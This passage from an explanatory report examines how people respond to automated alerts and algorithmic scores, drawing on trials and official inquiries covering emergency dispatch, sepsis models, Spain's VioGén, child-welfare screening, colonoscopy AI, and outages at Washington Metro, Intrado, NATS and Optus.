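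This might not have led to an accident for at least two reasons. The controllers had other alerts that worked well and warned them of conflicts earlier. They also got only about one false conflict alert a day, compared with 33 in the aged-care trial, so they were unlikely to be overloaded as well as distrustful. But there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so the study offers very little evidence of how controllers respond to them.

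### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A randomised trial can give a much clearer answer, because chance decides which staff see the alert. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen took part in one between September 2018 and December 2019. A dispatcher who recognises from a call that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

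*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that transcribed each call and assessed whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The software flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls and handled the other half as usual, without an alert.

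| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the software flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect between about 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Only about one alert in eight was for a confirmed arrest.

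The result was disappointing because the software alone had recognised 85 per cent of arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers. The alerts could add little because dispatchers who did not see them still recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests that the software flagged, well above their rate for arrests in general. An alert could improve the result only in the remaining 9.5 per cent, and only if dispatchers believed it.

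Dispatchers may have had trouble believing the alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reason for its predictions. A dispatcher who had already decided that the patient was breathing therefore had no new evidence except an alert that was usually wrong. The trial did not include explanations, so it is unknown whether one would have helped.

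The trial also provides little evidence about dependence. After years of using the alert, dispatchers might listen less carefully when no alert appears. Because Blomberg and colleagues randomised only flagged calls, they could not compare how dispatchers with and without the system handled the arrests it missed.

### Corti in Seattle

Seattle now uses a system from Corti, the company that supplied the Copenhagen software, on emergency medical calls, but for a different purpose. Beekman (2026), reporting for The Seattle Times, found that it listens to callers and prompts dispatchers to transfer some of them to a nurse-staffed call centre in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The live prompts began in December 2023, according to GeekWire. The Fire Department used them for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review.

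In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who believed a false alert might send help that nobody needed, because the alert was a cue to do more for a patient. The Seattle prompt is usually a cue to do less, so a dispatcher who accepts a wrong one may delay an ambulance for someone who needs it. This commission error would have the consequences of a missed emergency.

The department says the AI supports its dispatchers, and city officials say people still make the final decisions. Neither statement shows how often dispatchers would catch a wrong prompt. They work quickly, can't see the patient, and may never learn what happened to a caller after a transfer.

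GeekWire reports that the department's medical director credited the technology with increasing the number of calls sent to the nurse line. The increase may be a success if dispatchers used to send ambulances to people who only needed advice, since the prompts would free crews for more urgent cases. But it could also come from dispatchers deferring to the prompts. Suppose they used to transfer 100 callers a month, two of whom needed an ambulance, and with the prompts they transfer 150, six of whom need one. The error rate is only 4 per cent overall, but 8 per cent among the extra 50 callers.

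Seattle could measure this by withholding the prompts on a random share of calls, as Copenhagen did with its alerts, and checking how many callers in each group later needed urgent care. It would also need to compare results for different kinds of callers. NewsBreak's *AI now used on all Seattle 911 medical calls, experts urge review*, a summary written partly with AI tools, reports that a former city privacy chief warned in 2019 of unequal treatment by race, accent, disability or language. It also says that UW Medicine, a university health system, is evaluating the technology but has not yet published results. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, dated 31 August, still describes the system as a pilot, more than two and a half years after the live prompts began.

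### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked a model from Epic, a company that supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital:

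| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

About 12 per cent of the model's sepsis alerts were correct. The model also missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, so the absence of an alert told doctors little. Without the model, a doctor could have estimated a patient's chance of sepsis at 6.6 per cent, and the absence of an alert lowered that only to 5.4 per cent.

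Many of the true alerts would also not have surprised clinicians. Only 183 stays involved an alert for a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or about one alert in 38. The other true alerts were more like the conflict alerts that controllers receive after they have already acted. Wong and colleagues assessed the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to it, so their study is evidence that the alerts were poor but not that they caused alert fatigue. Epic has since released a new version, which may perform differently.

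Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) did look at responses, following 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used another early warning system, TREWS. After adjusting for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours. Quick responses may have saved lives, but staff chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and they may have been quicker with clear-cut cases or on wards with more staff. Adjusting for a patient's condition would not fully remove those differences. To isolate the alert's effect, researchers would have to withhold it from some patients at random.

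### When police act on a wrong number-plate alert

Some staff act on alerts too readily. Police forces use cameras that read number plates and alert officers when a plate is on a list of stolen vehicles. In San Francisco in 2009, one of these cameras misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate, and the system reported her car as stolen. The plate on the list belonged to a truck of a different make and colour.

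The officers in the camera car could not read Green's plate in the dark, and the system's picture was too blurred to help. They radioed the alert to colleagues. A sergeant then pulled up behind her at a red light, where he could have compared her plate with the one on the list, but he stopped her without doing so. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her. In 2014 a federal appeals court overturned a judge's decision to end her lawsuit against the city without a trial.

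This was a commission error. The plate on the back of the car showed the correct information, and reading it would have taken seconds. Two sets of officers could have checked it, but each could leave the job to the other, so the second set added no protection. The sergeant had the plate in front of him, whereas the monitoring centre's operators in the aged-care trial had no pictures to check.

One stop cannot show how often this happens, and police figures can be hard to interpret. A force that counts every misread plate as an error will include alerts that officers checked and dismissed, where the camera made a mistake but the police did not. Counting only mistaken stops gives little information about how accurate the cameras are. A comparison with the number of stolen cars recovered is valid only if both figures come from the same set of alerts.

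## How often officials overrule algorithmic recommendations

In many agencies, an algorithm scores a case and an official can reject the score. If an agency logs each decision, it can calculate an override rate without running an experiment, although the rate alone does not show whether the official or the algorithm was right.

### Domestic violence scores in Spain

Since July 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a current or former partner. An officer fills in a form of risk indicators. The system weights the answers, adds them up and assigns a risk level, according to Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Women with high scores may get police patrols, while those with low scores mainly get follow-up calls, as The Star reported in *An algorithm told police she was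 safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

Accounts of VioGén usually report that officers accept its score 95 per cent of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces this figure to a 2014 study, which predates the rules that governed police assessments from 2019. Eticas's audit gives the same figure, but The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cautions that the audit relied on limited data. Officials also told The New York Times that the figure was about 95 per cent, according to its report in the AI Incident Database, but they may have made a new count or repeated the old one.

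Accounts also differ on whether officers kept the algorithm's score in 95 per cent of cases or left 95 per cent of all scores unchanged. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine each. If officers changed 5 per cent of scores, and the changes fell at random, about a third of the women would have had at least one score changed. If officers changed the score in 5 per cent of cases, far fewer women would have had one changed.

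The 95 per cent figure also predates the latest version, VioGén-2, which the police began using in October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced new rules on 30 June 2025 that let officers raise a risk level but not lower it. After the first assessment, officers can raise the level only based on signs that the form does not cover. In later assessments, they can also use information from other institutions.

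An officer who thinks a score is too high therefore has to leave it in place. If officers considered five scores in every 100 too low and 15 too high, they could change only the five. The records would then show 95 per cent acceptance, even though officers disagreed with 20 per cent of the scores.

The rule against lowering scores matters because VioGén's high scores seem to be less reliable than its low ones. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reports that the great majority of women rated low risk suffer no later attack, but neither do many of those rated high or extreme risk. Police protection probably prevented attacks on some of the women with higher ratings. The system also allows many false positives to avoid leaving a woman in danger without protection, which is a good reason to stop officers lowering scores. Because officers can't lower scores,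 the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much they trust the tool.

Officers can disagree with VioGén in ways that don't show up in an override rate. They complete the form themselves, after trying to check the answers with witnesses, relatives and other sources, so their judgement has already shaped the score. They can redo the form for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. The rules allow this so that officers can replace "don't know" answers with facts, but an officer who thought the result too low could also reconsider a borderline answer. Officers can also add protective measures without changing the level.

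### Whether the officers were right to accept the scores

About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm, according to Interior Ministry figures reported by The New York Times. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed found that 55 had negligible or low scores.

These figures show that relying on a low score can be dangerous, but not how often an officer should have overruled one. A score is an estimate of risk, so it can be accurate for a group even if some women in that group come to harm. If 14 in every 100 low-risk women report further violence, an officer would need some sign of which 14 scores to overrule. Killings are much rarer, and Martínez Garay argues that trying to predict them always produces a very high rate of false positives and that no system could reduce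 them to zero.

To find out whether officers trusted the scores too much, a reviewer could read what the police knew at the time in a sample of low-scored cases, without knowing what happened next. If the files often contained a clear warning that the form had missed, the officers should have raised more scores. The sample would have to include women who came to no harm, because otherwise the reviewer could not tell whether the same warning also appeared in thousands of other files. Martínez Garay's criticism that the authorities withhold the data needed for a full external audit is therefore serious.

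Overruling the system can also make a decision worse. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low and officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without making further inquiries. In 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the deficient protection she received. In an override rate, the officers' change would count as a sign of independent judgement. Officers could not make that change under the current rules, because they cannot lower a score and the "not appreciated" level no longer exists.

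### Why officials might accept a score they doubt

An official may accept a score for reasons other than its accuracy. Heavy workloads and outputs that are hard to verify can make people rely too much on a system even if they don't trust it, according to Kazim and Tomlinson's *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). For example, a caseworker with ten minutes per file may accept a doubtful score because she has no time to check it.

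Rejecting a score can also take more work than accepting it. An officer who raises a VioGén case from medium to high risk must ensure that someone reassesses it within seven days instead of thirty. The higher level also brings compulsory protective measures, and if the unit lacks the staff for them, the officer must tell a superior and record the problem in the system. It is unknown whether this extra work deters officers, but a service could test this by comparing how often busy and quiet units raise scores for similar cases.

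Officials may also overrule a tool less often as they gain experience with it. Spanish police were sceptical of VioGén at first, according to The Star. But officers with a lot of experience tend to trust its results, according to Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist quoted by ABC News who has helped to run the system since its early years. They may have learnt that it is usually right, or become less inclined to look for its mistakes.

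Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool's accuracy. The researchers who ran the teacher-evaluation experiments repeated them with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over a government algorithm that used nationality to flag benefit claimants for scrutiny. The civil servants were less likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a person. Kazim and Tomlinson report that the researchers attributed this to the scandal. If an agency's override rate rose after a similar scandal, managers might wrongly conclude that staff had become better at finding the tool's errors.

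An overall override rate can also hide unfair overrides. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to overrule an algorithm to impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white ones. Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the algorithm more often. Individual judges also treated black and white defendants with moderate risk scores differently. An agency that encouraged its staff to overrule the tool more often could widen such a gap.

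### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. The profile determined what help a person could get, such as training or an apprenticeship. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third profile were less likely to receive help. Job centres used the tool until 2019.

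The counsellors had some influence over the result before the algorithm produced it. They interviewed each person and then chose from set answers, including 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answers from the people they interviewed, to stop them gaming the system. People who didn't know the options would have struggled to point out a wrong choice.

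This makes the number of profiles that counsellors changed afterwards an especially poor guide to their independence. A counsellor who disliked the likely result could choose a different answer and leave the profile alone, which would not count as an override. Another might misunderstand someone, enter the wrong answer and accept the resulting profile, which would not count either.

A low rate of overruling would not have shown that staff valued the tool either. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres described the profiling as useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Many offices therefore went on using a tool they considered useless. These figures are shares of job centres, not of counsellors or decisions, so they do not show how often a profile was wrong.

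### A fault that tested staff in Allegheny County

A better test needs cases where the tool was wrong for a known reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, analyses such cases from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault produced wrong scores. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, for how likely a child was to be taken into care or reported again.

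The tool labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation if the score for the risk of being taken into care was 18 or higher. A worker could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. Investigating needed no approval, so accepting the recommendation took less effort than rejecting it.

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes missed parts of a family's history and showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which workers could choose whether to investigate. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse.

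Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but one should have had a 19. A worker who follows the screen will treat them alike. A worker who also uses other information will investigate the second family more often. For displayed scores from 11 to 15, the results were approximately:

| | Score was too low | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Workers decided to investigate | almost 60% | 30% |
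| Investigated cases in which the county then offered services | more than 50% | 15% |

Workers evidently did not follow the screen blindly. The second row suggests they had good reason to doubt many of the low scores, because the social workers who visited these families were also much more likely to open a case.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and did so noticeably only at the top of the scale. They rejected the recommendation to investigate in 34 per cent of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and in 43 per cent of those that should not have had the label. The higher rate for wrong labels is evidence that they were using judgement, whereas the overall rate alone could also mean that they distrusted a good tool. They still investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases, although some of those families may have needed an investigation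 anyway.

Allegheny's override rate of 34 per cent is much higher than VioGén's 5 per cent, but this does not show that its staff were more independent. The Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk cases, where workers could reduce the number of investigations by rejecting recommendations, whereas VioGén officers always add work when they change a score.

The fault provides stronger evidence than an override rate because it changed the scores workers saw without changing the families' circumstances. The researchers could also use the corrected scores as a benchmark, though these were still only predictions, not proof that a child was in danger. Some recalculated scores reflected information that changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, so a few apparent errors may not have been errors at the time.

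The errors were also not random. A false zero can lower a count only for a family with something on record. Workers had heard the call and could still see the correct records in another system. This made the fault much easier to notice than if, for instance, the model had given too little weight to a certain kind of injury. The results fit the earlier experiments, in which people usually caught errors when the correct information was in front of them.

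Workers investigated about the same share of cases that should have been labelled mandatory whatever score appeared on the screen, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share of such cases investigated had risen from 58 to 71 per cent after the county introduced the tool. If the displayed score had no effect, it is unclear what caused the rise. Perhaps the tool led workers to look at the records more carefully, or perhaps too few scores were badly wrong to reveal a difference.

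All of these workers had learnt to make decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the score would do as well. Even experienced staff might get worse at working without the tool, as Bainbridge feared.

### Doctors' results without AI after they had used it

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how experienced doctors performed without an AI system they had begun to use. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The AI system marks possible growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

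Four Polish clinics introduced the AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

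Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustments for patients' age and sex. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

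That description warrants caution because the patients may have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex would not fully correct for this. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

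Doctors may also have hurried because they had nearly twice as many of these procedures to do. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether examinations were rushed. They also had no comparison clinics that went through the same disruption without using AI.

Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, below the 28.4 per cent they had found unaided before the AI arrived. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain here would have raised the original rate to about 34 per cent. If doctors had only become worse at spotting growths, a system that pointed them out should have made up for much of the loss. A change in patients or a rush to finish could have reduced detection with or without AI. But doctors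 might also have become less careful with the camera on every day, and the AI cannot mark a growth that the camera never shows. After adjustment, the difference between the AI days and the earlier period was small enough to be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest starting rates did have the largest falls:

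| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall. If chance had raised the rates at clinics 1 and 3 and lowered them at the other two, the rates at the other two should have risen afterwards, and neither did.

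Even if using AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills but paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. When discussing other changes over time, they argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. This also counts against a rapid loss of skill from AI.

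The effect on patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers do not show harm, but they are too small to rule it out.

If the fall is real, it could also change how people interpret trials of the AI. Many trials compare procedures with AI to procedures without it. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, part of the apparent benefit comes from a weaker comparison group. In these clinics, results with AI were about 3 points better than unaided results in the same months, but about 3 points worse than unaided results before the AI was introduced.

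Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. A future trial could introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics, delay it at others, and compare how doctors in both groups perform without it. The trial could then remove the AI for several months to see how quickly detection recovers. Recovery within days would make inattention the more likely cause, while a slow recovery as doctors practised would suggest they had lost skill.

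## What official inquiries found after services failed

Disasters are rare, so studies of ordinary work seldom include one, while official inquiries start from a disaster and trace its causes. In the seven cases below, staff did not act on warnings, back-ups did not help, or people believed a system's output despite evidence against it. Only one case, a police force's use of a chatbot, involved AI. The others involved track sensors, security software, telephone networks, air traffic software and an accounting system.

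The older cases are still relevant because a screen full of useless alarms causes a controller much the same problem whether the alarms come from a trained model or a simple rule. But engineers could eventually trace most of the faults in those cases to a particular setting or component, which may be harder with AI.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. An automatic system should have kept the trains apart. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the crash to a fault in one track circuit.

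A track circuit is a stretch of rail with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The transmitter's signal reaches the receiver when the stretch is empty, but a train's wheels divert it, so the system treats a missing signal as a train. This design is normally safe because a broken wire would also register as a train. At Fort Totten, however, the transmitter had begun to produce a stray signal that leaked through the equipment racks to the receiver. It resembled the real signal, so the system showed the track as empty while a train was on it.

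The fault became dangerous on 17 June, when a crew finished replacing a component on the track. To get the circuit working, technicians had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. That was within its limits, but it made the stray signal strong enough for the receiver to register it as a valid one. Over the next five days the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it.

None of those trains crashed, because the system sent no speed instructions to a train it could not detect, and a train without instructions braked automatically. Most were moving fast enough to roll on to the next circuit, which detected them again. On 22 June one driver had slowed to about 25 miles an hour because of a train ahead, and his train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty circuit. The train behind, which was under automatic control, had also stopped. After 39 seconds the system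 sent it an instruction to travel at 55 miles an hour, and it hit the stationary train about 48 seconds later.

The train's driver pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the other train until it was too late to stop. The NTSB thought she had probably come to trust the system after it had safely stopped and restarted her train many times, and cited a 1993 flight-simulator experiment on complacency. Her reliance was reasonable, though, because she had nothing else to check until the other train came into view.

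Staff in the control centre had more information, at least in principle. Their software raised an alarm about 5,000 times a week because a circuit reported a train that did not seem to exist, and about 3,000 times a week because a circuit seemed to have missed a train. That averaged one alarm every 76 seconds across the network. Most came from about 100 of the 3,000 circuits.

Many of these alarms came from circuits that flickered between "occupied" and "vacant" with no train nearby, so the transit authority classified both kinds as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The software also removed a train from the screen, without an alarm, if every sign of it disappeared for 30 seconds. This rule was meant to clear "ghost" trains, which appeared more than 1,000 times a week, but it could also remove a real train that the circuits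 had stopped detecting.

The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to know about the coming collision or to warn either driver. It gave several reasons:

- It was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms.
- The software returned the circuit's symbol to normal without anyone having to respond, which hid how serious the fault was.
- So many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers.
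- The screens were for managing traffic, and did not give controllers enough information, or give it soon enough, to warn of an imminent crash.

The third reason is an inference from the number of alarms. The investigators had no data on how controllers' responses had changed over time, and the alarms would have vanished after a minute even for a controller who still paid attention to them. The Metro case is therefore weaker evidence of a cry-wolf effect than it first appears. It is much better evidence that an organisation can cause warnings to be ignored by choosing settings that delete them.

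Many of the alarms also correctly indicated faulty circuits. Controllers could not repair the circuits, so these alarms were useless to them, but a maintenance manager could have used them. Repairing the worst 100 circuits would have removed most of the alarms, and a daily list of circuits that had just started missing trains would probably have included the one at Fort Totten by 18 June.

The transit authority had an even better opportunity to find the fault. In 2005, trains nearly collided twice near Rosslyn station because a track circuit failed to detect them. Engineers then devised a more thorough circuit test, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The crew at Fort Totten would have found the fault if they had used the test after their work in June 2009. The NTSB named the failure to adopt the test as part of the probable cause, alongside the faulty equipment,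 and listed the authority's lack of a safety culture as a contributing factor.

Staff at Ireland's health service also had warnings before criminals encrypted its computers with ransomware on 14 May 2021. A review by the consultancy PwC found that the criminals had got in eight weeks earlier, when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. On 31 March, antivirus software detected two hacking tools on that employee's computer, but it was set only to record such threats, not to block them. The day before the attack, the service's security supplier reported unresolved threats on at least 16 systems, and staff responded by having servers restarted.

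These alerts were accurate, and in the last case a supplier had written to staff about them, so an accurate warning does not guarantee a useful response. PwC found that no senior manager was responsible for cybersecurity. So in both Washington and Ireland, a warning could reach the organisation without reaching anyone whose job was to find out what it meant.

### Back-ups that did not help

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, emergency calls stopped reaching 81 call centres in seven American states. More than 11 million people lost some or all of their 911 service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls failed. Nobody appears to have died as a result, according to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014).

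The calls passed through a hub in Englewood, Colorado, owned by a company called Intrado. Software there numbered each call before assigning it a line to a call centre that used an older type of connection. The programmers had set a maximum for these numbers. When the counter reached that maximum, the software stopped assigning lines, and callers heard a busy signal or nothing.

Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken the calls at once:

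| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:54 pm | The counter reaches its limit and calls begin to fail. |
| 12:54 am | The first low-level alarms appear at Englewood. |
| Between 12:58 and about 2:00 am | CenturyLink, which ran Washington State's 911 service with Intrado as its contractor, tells Intrado about failed calls. Accounts of the time differ. |
| 2:45 am | TCS, a company that helps to route internet calls, warns the phone provider Comcast. |
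| About 6:00 am | Intrado finds the fault and switches calls to Miami by hand. Service returns almost immediately. |

The equipment at Englewood raised several thousand alarms, but an Intrado administrator had accepted a default setting that graded them as low-level. According to Washington State's 911 office, the system then grouped about 4,500 of them into a summary. Grouping repeated alarms can be a sensible way to reduce alert fatigue, but here it meant that thousands of failed emergency calls attracted no more attention than a minor fault.

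The same low grade also prevented an automatic switch to Miami. Intrado's staff and the automatic switch both depended on one setting, though the company may have thought of them as separate protections. This is a common-cause failure, even though the back-up hub was working throughout.

An unrelated CenturyLink 911 outage in Oregon that night also slowed Intrado's engineers in diagnosing the fault. For several hours, people at both companies thought the two outages were connected, which was a reasonable guess because simultaneous outages in neighbouring states would often have the same cause.

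Local call centres' fallback was to send calls to a neighbouring centre, but this failed because the neighbours often depended on the same hub. Washington State had moved from about ten routing switches of its own to a system that relied on hubs in Colorado and Florida. The FCC acknowledged that consolidation had lowered costs, but warned that it made services too dependent on a few components unless providers had adequate back-ups.

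Staff at the affected Californian call centres could not tell that anything was wrong, because a failed connection looks the same to a dispatcher as a night with few calls. The centres learnt of the outage only when FCC investigators contacted them afterwards.

TCS noticed the problem when an alarm showed that its system had registered far fewer requests for callers' locations than calls that night. Call centres normally made such a request whenever they received a call that TCS had helped to route. TCS and Comcast then sent Comcast's emergency calls to a separate call centre. TCS could not have known about Intrado's counter, but it could detect the problem without that knowledge because it was checking whether calls arrived. Intrado later added its own alarm based on the share of calls completed.

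Miami was also a less independent back-up than its performance suggests. Intrado raised the counter's limit at both hubs after the outage, so Miami evidently had the same kind of counter but had not reached the limit. If the two hubs had started together and shared the calls equally, both might have failed on the same night.

On 28 August 2023, the flight-planning system at NATS, which manages most of Britain's air traffic, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two places, thousands of miles apart, with the same code. The software could not identify which part of the route crossed British airspace, so it shut down. The back-up took over, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about twenty seconds.

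Running two copies of the same software protects against a broken disk or a power cut, but not against an input that neither copy can handle. In this case the back-up gave no protection, whereas Intrado's would have worked if anyone had switched to it. A later section covers how to calculate the benefit of duplicate systems whose failures are related.

The NATS software at least failed visibly. It shut down to maintain safety, and staff had to process flight plans by hand, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*. This was much slower, and airlines had to cancel or delay hundreds of flights. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* estimates that the failure affected 700,000 passengers, of whom about 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 faced delays of more than three hours. The shutdown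 was very disruptive, but without it controllers would have been working with flight plans that might be wrong.

A late call to a senior engineer and a login problem, both unrelated to the flight plan, slowed the system's repair. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that a junior engineer on site began checks immediately. Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024) reported that a more senior engineer got a call 34 minutes later, and then had trouble logging in because the system could not readily verify the password. When a fallback relies on an expert, delays in contacting them, logging them in or getting them to the site also delay the repair.

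When emergency calls failed on the Australian network Optus in September 2025, a back-up did not help and warnings were ignored. Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN, Australia's national broadband company. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished a detailed account of her findings.

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade a firewall. An Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment first as a precaution, although nobody had done so in six earlier upgrades of the same type. Isolation was safe only if somebody also redirected the calls that passed through the equipment. Nokia chose instructions from 2022 that did not automatically include this step, and three reviewers missed the omission.

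Ordinary calls soon switched to another route, but emergency calls did not, because each one had to register with the network again. Whether it then connected depended on the phone's software and the network's timers. A phone that cannot reach Optus should try another company's network, but only 66 of the 605 attempted emergency calls connected this way. Another 84 connected through a different Optus route, and the remaining 455 failed.

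One timer setting may have contributed to phones failing to switch networks, although the review had not fully explained why so many failed. The timer controlled how long a phone kept trying before looking for an alternative. Other Australian networks set it to between 150 and 600 seconds, but Optus had cut it to 10 seconds to fix a problem in which some Google phones could not reconnect to the emergency service after a failed call.

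The first alert came within minutes of the upgrade starting, and Nokia's staff dismissed it as a side effect. A second came about half an hour later. Optus's staff asked whether it was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. Staff who checked the work afterwards did not notice that the rate of failed calls was rising. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a failure confined to a few states was hard to see.

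Telstra, which answers emergency calls from all networks before passing them to the police, fire or ambulance service, could not see the Optus outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* quotes Telstra's explanation that 66 extra calls across three states over 14 hours would not stand out, and that it saw no noticeable drop in calls from Optus.

Five customers phoned Optus that day to say they could not reach the emergency number. The staff who took their calls followed a script about immediate danger and passed none of the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m., more than 13 hours after the first alert. Engineers restored the service less than an hour later.

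Reports have linked the outage to two deaths. In July 2026 the Australian Communications and Media Authority sued Optus, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call duties, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet. Optus said it was reviewing them and would respond, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel's Optus* (2026).

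### Outputs that people believed despite the evidence

From 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. It often showed shortfalls in branch accounts, which the sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to make up themselves. Many of them said the software was wrong. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, false accounting and similar crimes, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office.

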